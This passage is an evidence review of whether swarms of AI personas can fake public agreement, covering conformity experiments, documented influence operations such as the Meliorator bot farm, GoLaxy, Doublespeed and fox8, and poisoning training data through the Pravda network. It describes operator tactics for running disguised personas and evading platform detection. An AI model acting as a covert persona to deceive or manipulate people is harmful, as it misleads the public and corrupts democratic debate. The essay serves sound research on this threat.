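When a single agent disagreed with them, participants moved 0.16 points away from its view on a six-point scale. When three agents split the same arguments between them, participants moved 0.51 points towards their view. This difference appeared when the topic was video games but not when it was self-driving cars. Five agents had no more effect than three, but when they agreed with participants, they left them with more extreme opinions than three did. The comparison with five is a little uncertain, because participants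 in that group were about seven years younger on average and the researchers found younger people easier to influence.

This is some of the best evidence for synthetic consensus, because only the number of speakers changed. A participant who knows that three chatbots may draw on the same data has little reason to find them more convincing than one, but many apparently did. They also reported more pressure to agree. That is surprising because *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reviews earlier work and concludes that artificial agents reliably influence people as sources of information, but only sometimes through people's wish to fit in.

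Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers on questions with right answers. The 348 participants made 50 predictions each, such as whether a person described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year. For each prediction, they answered, read the advice of one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. On the income task, participants who disagreed with a panel of three switched to its answer 84 per cent of the time if it was unanimous and 44 per cent if it was split. For predictions about reoffending, the figures were 56 and 28 per cent.

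Unanimous panels also led people to abandon correct answers. On the income task, participants whose first answer was correct kept it 60 per cent of the time when one adviser agreed with them and the rest were wrong, but only 21 per cent of the time when every adviser was wrong. The number of advisers made little difference overall. These results resemble Asch's findings with human majorities, and again suggest that a few visible dissenters could greatly reduce a swarm's influence. But Tsuchiya and Baba didn't decide which cases would split the panel. The advisers may have agreed on the cases where the profile pointed most clearly one way, and people might have been more willing to reconsider their answers on those cases anyway.

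A single AI voice may be enough to make people conform if it gives good reasons. In Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, 165 people answered moral dilemmas alone, on a video call where four of six actors answered before them, or after a recorded voice that they took for an AI system. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the six actors, 1.23 with an AI voice that gave reasons, and 1.56 with an AI voice that gave only its answer. Ordinary conversation with one chatbot can also have little effect. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), it did not shift opinions significantly more than reading fixed statements did.

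### Watching another agent give in

Operators can also use a persona as an example for people to follow. In the swimming pool story, the persona might oppose the sale at first and then be persuaded by a neighbour. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested something similar with 480 people in Japan, 120 in each of four groups. One agent urged participants to eat more healthily. In three of the groups, a second agent called Yuu received the same advice. Yuu began as a sceptic and then either accepted the advice in the third of five turns or stayed sceptical to the end.

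Participants' acceptance jumped in the turn when Yuu was persuaded. When Yuu had first chatted with them about everyday habits, those who saw Yuu persuaded changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw Yuu hold out. Without the small talk, a persuaded Yuu was 0.43 points less effective. This fits the idea that months of chat about things like roadworks and missing cats could make a swarm more persuasive.

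But a persuaded Yuu did not change attitudes significantly more than having no Yuu at all. An unpersuaded Yuu had a clearer effect, reducing attitude change by 0.36 points compared with the group that had no second agent. So the evidence is stronger that a visible sceptic reduces persuasion than that a visible convert increases it. Before the chat, participants had also practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded, which may have revealed what the researchers were interested in. And the attitude measure compared answers to two different questions, how people usually ate and how they would like to eat in future.

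### When people don't know who is artificial

A real swarm would hide that it is made of AI agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also hid that their agents were AI. Players in random pairs described an abstract shape and then saw how similar their descriptions were. The groups played 40 rounds, with AI agents making up from none to three-quarters of the players.

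When AI agents made up one-eighth of the group, its members ended up agreeing 8 per cent more closely than in groups made up only of people. At one-third, agreement fell by 23 per cent. At three-quarters it recovered, but the group described things the way the agents did. Groups led by people talked about a sitting rabbit, while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares. When agents made up one-third or more of the group, people moved further towards the agents' descriptions than the agents moved towards theirs. When the researchers told agents to stick to their own descriptions, the group agreed less, but the agents gained more influence over the ideas that survived.

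People at first resisted partners they suspected of being AI, although nobody had labelled the players. This resistance weakened as the agents' descriptions became common in the group, which supports the worry that persistence can wear people down. But as in the naming game, the players had a reason to match one another and no stake in what they called the shape.

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to a public debate in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*. They arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each one a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. A participant saw the statements at neighbouring positions, without learning whether a person or an AI had written them. The participant then chose the statement they thought the group would most likely accept and rewrote it. The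 experiment ran for eight rounds, with someone new taking the position each time.

In the mixed network, half people and half agents, statements against the claim disappeared. Its final polarisation score was 0.20, compared with 0.45 in the network of people. But the researchers ran each of these two networks only once. They ran the all-AI network 21 times, and the published margin of error implies that single runs typically differed from their average by about 0.3, more than the 0.25 gap between the mixed and human networks. The agents also had no side to promote, and nobody asked participants what they believed about red meat.

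### A feed full of agents

*Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) describes the experiment most like scrolling through a swarm's posts. Each of 122 people spent ten minutes alone on an imitation of X, where 30 AI accounts had been debating a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The posts were either heated or moderate, and the feed was either balanced, 70 per cent in favour, or 70 per cent against.

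Neither the tone nor the tilt had a significant effect on opinions. People who saw a heated feed tilted against the payment moved 0.41 points against it on a five-point scale, more than any other group, but with about 20 people per group this could be chance. Participants did notice the tone, rating heated debates as far more polarised than moderate ones. The tilt made no overall difference to how biased they thought the debate was, so an operator might be able to fill much of a feed without arousing suspicion. The questionnaire measured how far apart the two sides seemed, but not which seemed larger.

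Even comments from other people may have little effect on opinion in a single sitting. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three peer comments on each of three topics, and the overall spread of opinion hardly changed.

*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 29 people discussed giving to a children's charity with five agents that they knew to be artificial. Participants whose agents matched their ethnicity, age, gender and job perceived a stronger norm of giving and felt more pressure than those whose agents were unlike them. Average donations, which came out of participants' pay, rose from 23 cents to $1.04 in the matched group and from 16 to 38 cents in the other. The study had no comparison group without agents, and the agents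 gave arguments for donating, so the effect of their agreement can't be separated from the effect of their arguments.

### Estimates, statements and lasting beliefs

The argument has the least evidence for its first step, that fake agreement gives people a false estimate of what others think. Feng and colleagues asked about norms within the group of agents rather than among the public, and participants who said that those agents favoured giving were right. Gaubert and colleagues asked what a group would accept, but didn't check whether agents had made people's answers less accurate.

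There is better evidence that people change what they say or do in front of agents than that they change what they believe. Chen's players adopted the agents' descriptions, and Feng's participants gave more money. Most of the remaining results are private ratings taken minutes after the exposure. These are better evidence of belief than a remark made in front of a group, but someone might change their rating after a chat and return to their old opinion within days. None of these experiments tested whether a new belief lasted for weeks, as it would need to for a swarm to change a vote.

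### How the laboratory differs from a swarm

Most of the chats involved five agents or fewer and lasted under an hour. The personas in the swimming pool story had months to build trust, so short experiments may understate what a swarm can do. They may also overstate it, because participants in a paid study have to read what the agents write, and often have to reply, while residents can scroll past. In many of the chats, no other person was present to disagree with the agents, whereas Helen Marsh still had hundreds of people defending her.

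Knowing that the agents are artificial could make people conform more or less. They might dismiss a chatbot's opinion on parking charges because it doesn't drive, or defer to it because they think it knows more than a person would. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, found that people who reported more social exclusion conformed less to opinions from AI, but no less to opinions from humans. If that holds for swarms, socially excluded people could be less swayed by an openly artificial crowd than by a disguised one.

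People can recognise a bot and still be influenced by it. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70 per cent of participants chose to follow a bot at least once, and it kept influencing them even though they were partly aware of it. However, that bot was giving accurate information. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot brought new arguments into group discussions even when it was labelled as AI. Neither experiment had a majority of bots, so it remains largely unknown how people respond when they learn that a majority is made of bots.

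### A proper test of the warning

A decisive experiment would have to separate the effect of many apparent people from the effect of their arguments. Imagine a discussion site where people spend six weeks debating whether a charitable fund should repair a swimming pool or plant a park. Each participant sees their own copy of the site, with real people's posts on both sides. The researchers then assign participants at random to one of four versions:

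- Thirty AI personas favour the park and pass for separate people.
- The same personas favour the park, but a notice explains that one organiser runs them all.
- One AI account makes the same arguments for the park.
- There are no AI accounts.

The comparison between the first two versions matters most, because they are meant to differ only in whether participants can see the common source. In both, the agents would follow the same instructions and be free to adapt. In every version, half the participants should see many real objections to the park and half only a few, to test how much opposing views protect people from being swayed.

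The researchers would offer a prize for accurately estimating how many other participants favour the park. They would also record what participants post and hold two secret ballots, one at the end of the debate and one a month later, both before revealing the personas. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is a partial model, based on one-to-one chats. It measured belief before the conversation, just after it and again after researchers had explained the deception, and one of its studies also recorded what people would post in public. Only ballots from the version without AI accounts should count towards the fund, so that the manipulation doesn't decide where real money goes.

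If the warning about synthetic consensus is right, votes should shift more when participants don't know that one organiser runs the personas, and the difference should last. If the hidden personas changed people's estimates of how many others agree but not their votes, Schroeder and colleagues would be right that swarms can create an illusion of agreement but wrong that it sways votes. If votes shifted just as far when participants knew about the organiser, the cause would be the arguments or the repetition.

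Such a gap might be small, and detecting a small gap takes a large sample. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. For a difference of 0.1, that is 1,600 people per group. Lee and Lee's experiment had about 42 people per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 or more.

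People also drop out. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) uses data from an experimental social network with 225 recruits, of whom 86 took an active part and 32 came every day. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,200 people to get 1,600 active ones, or nearly 17,000 for all four versions. AI stand-ins would be cheaper, but the title of *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* indicates that they are poor at simulating how people change their minds.

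Researchers could avoid the recruiting problem by releasing agents on a real forum, but the people there wouldn't have agreed to take part. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments from one such experiment, in which covert AI accounts tried to persuade forum members. Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of members without consent, but only after the experiment had ended. Participants in the six-week study could agree beforehand to take part knowing that some accounts might not be what they seem. That would make them more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study might underestimate the effect.

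Separate copies of the site would also miss one step in the argument, in which people who have changed their minds pass the new opinion on. To measure that step, researchers would have to compare whole communities whose members can talk to one another. Each community would count as roughly one observation, however many people it contained.

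## Has AI already been used to fake public agreement?

Companies and governments have already used AI to create crowds of fake people and write some of their posts. In the best-documented cases, though, people still controlled the accounts, and nobody has shown that any of these crowds changed public opinion.

Marcus and colleagues argue in their essay that the danger is real, citing a Russian network of 968 accounts, an estimate that one in five accounts in some online conversations is automated, and two companies, GoLaxy and Doublespeed. Examples like these could show that AI wrote the posts, that one operator ran many personas, that the accounts coordinated themselves, or that people changed their minds. An example can establish one of these without providing evidence for the others.

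### A Russian bot farm with 968 accounts

In July 2024 the US government announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two internet domains that Russian operators had used to register the accounts. An editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT led development of the software behind them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, then set up a group with access to the software. The Kremlin approved and funded the group.

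In the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), American, Dutch and Canadian agencies explained how Meliorator worked. An operator logged in to a control panel with tabs for "souls" and "thoughts". Under "souls", the operator picked a type of person, and the software filled in the location, biography and political views and generated profile photos with AI. The "thoughts" tab contained the accounts' possible actions, such as liking, reposting and commenting, which the software carried out as preset scenarios. Accounts with full profiles did most of the posting, while those with nearly blank profiles mainly liked existing posts.

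This is clear evidence that one operator ran many personas and that AI helped invent them, but weaker evidence that AI wrote the posts. The FBI's director spoke of AI-generated disinformation, but most of the examples in the Justice Department's announcement are videos of Vladimir Putin, including one about Poland's borders that a supposed Minneapolis resident posted.

The accounts also lacked the adaptability that Schroeder and colleagues require of a swarm. The software could answer direct messages, but the FBI and its partners found that it generally didn't, to limit the need to respond in real time. The developers had started buying infrastructure in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department claimed that the accounts had changed anyone's opinion.

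### One account in five

Marcus and colleagues write that a 2025 analysis of major events found "roughly one in five accounts/posts" to be automated. The figure matches the one in Ng and Carley's *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025), which analysed about five billion tweets by some 200 million users. A program called BotHunter labelled each user as a bot or a human. Across seven collections of tweets, it labelled an average of about 20 per cent of users as bots, with a peak of 43 per cent for the 2020 US election.

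The percentage refers to accounts, not posts, and the tweets date from before ChatGPT. Some are about elections and the pandemic, and others are about the superhero films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*. Ng and Carley count any automated account as a bot, including one that posted public health updates about the coronavirus. The accounts could also belong to thousands of different owners, so the figure doesn't measure how many accounts that looked like separate people shared an operator.

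Programs that detect bots also make mistakes, so the percentage of accounts they flag can be a poor estimate of the percentage that are bots. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots. A program that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the 900 people will flag 20 per cent of the accounts, twice the true share of bots.

Ng and Carley found that bots relied on easily automated features, such as extra hashtags, while humans were more likely to reply in threads. The study is evidence that automation was common before modern AI. But a swarm's personas would spend much of their time replying in threads, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI now fakes agreement.

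### What the GoLaxy documents show

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive of leaked papers at Vanderbilt University, Goldstein and Benson describe a firm that harvests data, profiles individuals and deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they wrote that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) is slightly more cautious, stating that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" such campaigns.

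GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or other elections, according to a copy of the *New York Times* report in the AI Incident Database. The report adds that an employee unhappy about pay and conditions seems to have leaked the papers. Most of the papers are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Any work GoLaxy did in 2020 predates the chatbots that make a swarm plausible today. GoLaxy has close ties to the Chinese state, but Defense One (2025) reported no public confirmation that the government directly controls it.

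Readers of the same documents have reached very different conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes a system that targeted 117 members of the US Congress, with accounts that "listened, learned, and persuaded". But evidence that the accounts persuaded anyone would have to come from the people who read their posts, and a file on a politician shows only that somebody gathered information.

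Ohlberg (2026) reads the evidence more cautiously. Her German Marshall Fund report, *Outsourcing Influence*, compares the leaked papers with Chinese company websites and procurement records. She reports that GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that produce comments, reposts and likes on their own, but researchers who examined the fake accounts in its files found them at an early stage and saw no sign of sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems seemed to be largely in testing, and most products on the Chinese market still depended on human operators. GoLaxy was also short of money and struggled to create personas on Facebook.

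Ohlberg also explains why GoLaxy found it hard to grow. Western platforms had become good at spotting bulk automation, so the firm ran each persona from its own device, with a stable internet address and activity that fitted one time zone. This made the accounts harder to link to one another, but each one took more work. Marcus and colleagues write that it now "costs pennies to coordinate a fake mob". That may be true of producing the text, but an operator who must keep every persona on its own device also has to pay for the devices.

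### A phone farm for hire

Doublespeed, an American start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses phones to run social media accounts. It advertised a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts", according to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*. AI generates the accounts and posts, and a person does the last 5 per cent of the work as "touch up". A blogger's 2025 summary under the same title gives prices of $1,500 to $7,500 a month and notes that Doublespeed says it doesn't support political efforts.

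A hacker later got into Doublespeed's systems. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reports that at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts were promoting products, often without saying that the posts were advertisements. The hacker could take control of more than 1,000 phones. In another break-in, described in 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*, an intruder tried to make the accounts call Doublespeed's investor the "antichrist".

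A stranger could attempt this because one controller ran all those apparent people. Doublespeed is therefore strong evidence that centrally controlled AI personas are already a commercial product. The published details don't show that the accounts coordinated themselves, or that viewers bought anything because of them. The company or a thief could use the service for politics, but the accounts that the hack exposed were selling products.

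### The bots that gave themselves away

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes the clearest early case of AI writing for a fake crowd. The *Science* essay doesn't include this case, although Menczer coauthored both. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. An automated account that posts whatever the model returns will occasionally post a refusal.

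The search found 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100, about three-quarters probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. The researchers collected every account that linked to those sites and found a network of 1,140, which they named fox8. Its accounts used stolen selfies and mainly promoted cryptocurrency. They followed and replied to one another, so their posts seemed to attract interest.

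Programs designed to recognise AI-written text couldn't reliably tell fox8's posts from human ones, but the connections between its accounts were more revealing. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of people and bots that had posted the same phrase.

Yang and Menczer did not measure whether anyone believed the accounts or bought cryptocurrency. In the article that Stuff republished in 2026, Menczer wrote that the accounts had gained "significant numbers of followers and influence". In the original study, they averaged only 74 followers each, about 14 of which were other fox8 accounts.

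Menczer also wrote in 2026 that the threat of swarms was no longer theoretical and that "these tactics" were already in use. Fox8 supports this if he meant AI-written posts and fake engagement. It gives much less support to the claim that agents already study their audience and change their approach, because the published evidence doesn't show its bots doing this.

### Bots that recommend neutrality

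Puma Shen, a Taiwanese member of parliament who campaigns against Chinese disinformation, has described bots in Taiwan that urge people to stay neutral. This example is closer to the essay's argument than a scam or a video of Putin. Advice to stay neutral contains no factual claim to correct. If enough apparent neighbours say that sensible people don't take sides, someone with a firm view of China may begin to seem extreme.

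Shen's account shows what synthetic consensus might look like in a real dispute, but Shen is a politician with a stake in it. Many Taiwanese people may sincerely prefer neutrality, and their posts would look much the same. Researchers would need evidence about who controls the accounts to tell sincere posts from fake ones, and they would need to know what readers thought before and after seeing the posts to measure their effect.

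### What companies and reporters found in 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can see what propagandists ask its models to do. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, whom the company had banned.

The first group seems to have worked for a private technology firm that had provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans from various backgrounds and posted comments and comic strips on X saying that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They included links to genuine news stories. Many real Americans were already worried about their bills, so the group was trying to amplify an existing opinion, much as the consultant in the swimming pool story did with the complaints about mould.

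The group also had ChatGPT edit a report on its work on Facebook. The report's plan was to build believable personas with daily lives, have the accounts interact, keep spare accounts, and repeatedly test topics, formats and audiences. The consultant's thirty personas did much the same, except that in the group's plan people were to do the planning and testing, with a chatbot's help.

The second group asked for large batches of short comments criticising American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI found little or no visible engagement with most of the posts and no sign that either campaign had spread beyond its own activity. The company has a commercial interest in portraying opposition to data centres as foreign propaganda, so its admission that the campaign failed is more believable.

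Other operators may be posting less and imitating people better. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* used machine learning to identify pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The number of posts roughly halved, while the accounts posted more slowly and used more images and languages, according to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*. This would fit a move from botnets towards convincing personas. But part of the fall could be a failure of detection, because the count would also leave out any accounts that became good enough to escape the software.

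Before the US midterm elections in November, reporters found AI-generated supporters of Donald Trump on TikTok and Instagram. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes a video in which a woman in a red hat asks Trump voters to announce themselves in the comments and promises them "a new follower from Texas". The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the same characters appeared on several accounts, some of which followed each other. Reporters found no comparable left-wing network.

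These accounts make Trump's support look larger than it is, whatever their purpose. But The Star reported in May that it was unclear who ran them or whether they were coordinated. They could come from one political operator or from many people who separately noticed that such videos attract followers, and only the first would be synthetic consensus.

### Four levels of automation

In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues still described fully autonomous swarms as "primarily experimental". Their four-level scale helps to show what the known cases lack. At level 1, people use AI to write posts. At level 2, people direct distinct personas. At level 3, agents adapt with less supervision, and at level 4, they revise their own aims.

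According to the paper, coordination should not be taken as a sign of autonomy. A thousand accounts that repost messages from a central schedule are well coordinated, but they make no decisions of their own.

Applied to the cases above, the ladder gives roughly these results:

| Case | AI-made content | Many personas, one operator | Agents coordinate themselves | Effect on opinion | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
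| 968 accounts on X | Profiles and photos; posts unclear | Yes | No, preset scenarios | Not measured | 2 |
| One in five accounts | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not measured | None |
| GoLaxy | Yes, partly in testing | Yes, at an early stage | Largely in testing | Not measured | 2, aiming for 3 |
| Doublespeed | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not measured | 2 |
| Fox8 | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not measured | 2 |
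| Neutrality bots in Taiwan | Reported | Not established | Not established | Not measured | Unclear |
| Campaigns OpenAI found in 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, people ran them | Little or no engagement | 1 to 2 |
| Pro-Trump avatars | Yes | Operator unknown | Unknown | Not measured | Unclear |

Fox8 is the hardest to assign to a level. Its owner evidently supervised it very little, since nobody stopped the accounts from posting ChatGPT's refusals, and in that respect it was more autonomous than the Russian bot farm. But there is no evidence that the accounts learned from the response to their posts, which the third level requires.

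The gap between the second and third levels may also be smaller than the table suggests. The operators OpenAI banned planned to test different topics and audiences, and had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions. They would approach the third level if they let a program read the test results and choose the next message. Readers might not notice the change, but the operators could run many more personas with the same staff.

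### What happened to opinion in 2016

The best evidence about whether an operation using fake people changed opinions comes from the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran, without modern AI, during the 2016 US presidential election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans to surveys they had answered before and during the election campaign.

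The researchers counted an exposure whenever a post from a foreign influence account appeared in someone's timeline between April and November, but they couldn't know whether the person had read it. Most of these posts appeared there because ordinary users the person followed had retweeted them.

About 15 people, or 1 per cent of the respondents, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. The *Science* article describes this as 1 per cent of users seeing 70 per cent of the campaign's "content", which is slightly different, because the same post adds another exposure each time it reaches another timeline. People who called themselves strong Republicans, the voters who least needed persuading to support Trump, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

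In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical respondent received none from the Russian accounts, but a few people received so many that they raised the average to four.

Eady and colleagues looked for effects by comparing each person's answers over time. People placed themselves on a 100-point scale for eight issues, such as the proposed wall on the Mexican border, and said where they thought each candidate stood. Those with more exposure did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of the 18 measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

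They found no meaningful link with voting either. In their model, Trump's vote among respondents was 0.18 percentage points lower than it would have been without the Russian posts, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. The interval excludes a large swing towards Trump, but not a swing of a fraction of a point, which could matter in a very close state. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, though Clinton would have needed other states as well to win the election.

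The study didn't randomly assign people to see the posts, so it can't establish cause and effect. If heavily exposed users differed from the others in some way that changed during the campaign, that difference could hide a real influence. The study also covers only Twitter posts, not Russian activity on Facebook or the hacking of political targets.

The surveys asked people what they thought and where they believed the candidates stood, but the published measures don't include how many other Americans they believed agreed with them. This also limits what the surveys can show about synthetic consensus, because the Russian accounts could have distorted that estimate without changing anyone's vote.

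Schroeder and colleagues reply that Russia's campaign aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust as well as to persuade. Eady and colleagues also acknowledge that a foreign campaign may succeed through the reaction it provokes, including years of argument about whether an election was fair. A study of individual voters' exposure would miss that effect, because people who never saw a Russian post could still lose faith in the result.

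The second part of the reply in *Science* is that human operators cost money, post at a limited pace and take time to learn what works. AI could help with volume. Matching the 141 daily posts from news media and politicians would have taken about 35 times as many Russian posts per person, which would be unreasonably expensive with human writers but less of a problem with software. Better targeting might also reach undecided voters instead of strong Republicans.

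But studies of ordinary election campaigns also tend to find very small effects, even when professionals target their messages well. AI would have a larger effect only if apparent agreement persuades people in a way that advertising doesn't, and the experiments with AI majorities have not yet shown this for votes.

### Slow adoption or poor visibility?

Inga Trauthig, who studies propaganda, objects that propagandists adopt new tools slowly. If so, a technique that works in a laboratory may take years to reach a political campaign, if it ever does. The Russian bot farm somewhat supports this. RT had access to the farm's software as early as 2022, and in June 2024 the software still worked only on X, although its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

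The Chinese market that Ohlberg describes offers another reason for delay. Many of its customers are local governments that already have human commenters, and they have long paid for apps that assign the commenters tasks and check that they have done them. A director who has to answer for every message may also prefer employees who follow a script to AI agents that might improvise.

Propagandists have adopted AI much faster where it saves labour but leaves the decisions to them. Fox8 was posting ChatGPT's text within five months of the chatbot's release. Schroeder and colleagues cite a report of an AI-assisted pro-government network in Rwanda, and a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it began using AI, with no detected loss of credibility. Trauthig's objection is therefore more convincing for the third and fourth levels than for the first. The objection is also about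 how quickly the industry adopts AI, and a few early adopters could do harm while most of the industry waited.

The reply is that outsiders would probably not know if somebody had already moved faster. Fox8 was discovered because its programmers forgot to filter out the AI's refusals, and in the Stuff article Menczer calls it "only the tip of the iceberg", since better programmers would avoid that mistake. An employee apparently leaked GoLaxy's papers, a hacker exposed Doublespeed, US investigators had a warrant, and OpenAI could examine its own users' requests. Fox8 is the only one of these cases that academics found by searching public posts. Menczer writes that researchers have since lost the access to platform data that made such work possible, and that the US government has dismantled programmes that tracked hostile campaigns.

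By Bayes' rule, finding no swarm is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more likely to find one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a large political swarm was active this year. If investigators would have found such a swarm nine times in ten but found none, the estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. If they would have found it only three times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 41 per cent. Finding nothing in a poor search is weak evidence that swarms are absent, but it should never raise the estimate.

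Known cases may also be unrepresentative, because investigators are more likely to catch careless operators and often step in before a campaign has had time to work. In GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo says that the operations in an earlier report were largely disrupted in their early stages. Their small audiences are therefore weak evidence of what a patient and skilful operator could achieve.

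Before the midterms, the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, urged AI companies to publish regular reports on how foreign influence operations use their tools. These would help, but a company can report only on people who use its own systems. OpenAI notes that the Chinese strategy for these operations emphasises models that operators download and run themselves. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models of this kind, running on ordinary computers, wrote political posts for invented personas. Nobody has publicly tested these models in a coordinated campaign, and if an operator did so in secret, no AI company would have the prompts.

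## Is faked agreement the main harm?

Schroeder and colleagues list synthetic consensus first among several harms in their *Science* article, though only the article's publicity calls it the main danger. Faked agreement is probably the harm most specific to swarms, since a lone liar can't produce it. Several of the other harms look easier to cause, however, and one of them, general distrust, partly counteracts faked agreement.

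Two of the harms depend on people overestimating how many others hold a view. Swarms can spoil a crowd's judgement or tip a community's norms only if people count the personas as separate members of the public. Most of the other harms could occur even if nobody made that mistake.

### Harms that need no false majority

A single voice can be enough to keep people from voting. In 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The calls didn't have to mislead anyone about public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a more systematic version, in which agents run thousands of experiments an hour and infer from the responses how people intend to vote. An operator could add personas who say that nobody they know is bothering to vote, but giving people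 the wrong election date would work without them.

Swarms might also tell different groups different things. In Helen Marsh's town, personas could warn drivers that she plans to double the parking charges, and warn cyclists that she has secretly promised to scrap the cycle lanes. The two groups would then judge her on different claims. One persona in each group might be enough to do this. This harm conflicts with synthetic consensus, because an operator can hardly keep two groups apart while making them seem to agree on the same question.

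The evidence that tailoring messages helps is also thin. Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections* cites research by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in which GPT-4's political messages persuaded people, but those tailored to the reader did no better than generic ones. GPT-4 is an old model now, and a fixed message is a weaker test of tailoring than months of conversation would be.

Only part of the harm from harassment comes from faked agreement. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to bury politicians, journalists and whistleblowers in abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to how the victims respond. Suppose the developer's consultant uses the thirty personas to threaten the councillor who leads the opposition to selling the swimming pool. She may conclude that the town hates her, and that harm depends on faked agreement. But even if she knew that one man had sent all the threats,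 she would still have to read them, and she might be more frightened.

The consultant also needs to affect only one person. If the councillor resigns, the opposition loses its leader even though no resident has changed their mind. So evidence that voters are hard to persuade offers little reassurance here.

The last harm Schroeder and colleagues list is the loss of faith in courts, electoral commissions and statistics offices. In the extreme case, doubts grow until the public will accept a postponed election. A false rumour about ballot boxes can start this without any faked agreement. Faked agreement could still help a government that wanted an excuse to postpone an election, because the government could point to an apparent public outcry even if it had fooled few people. This harm is the most speculative on the list, because the doubts would have to spread and officials would have to act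 on them, and the *Science* article cites no study of either step.

### Text planted for machines

An operator can also use a swarm to target language models, by flooding the web with invented chatter that may end up in the next model's training data. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and say the threat is real. Their evidence is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites that attract few human readers and duplicate articles across hundreds of addresses.

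A French government agency exposed the network in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), or nearly 10,000 a day. Its sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

This is good evidence that somebody is trying to influence AI models. People disagree about whether it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. The developers of the TildeOpen model cite that figure as a reason for filtering the network out of their training data.

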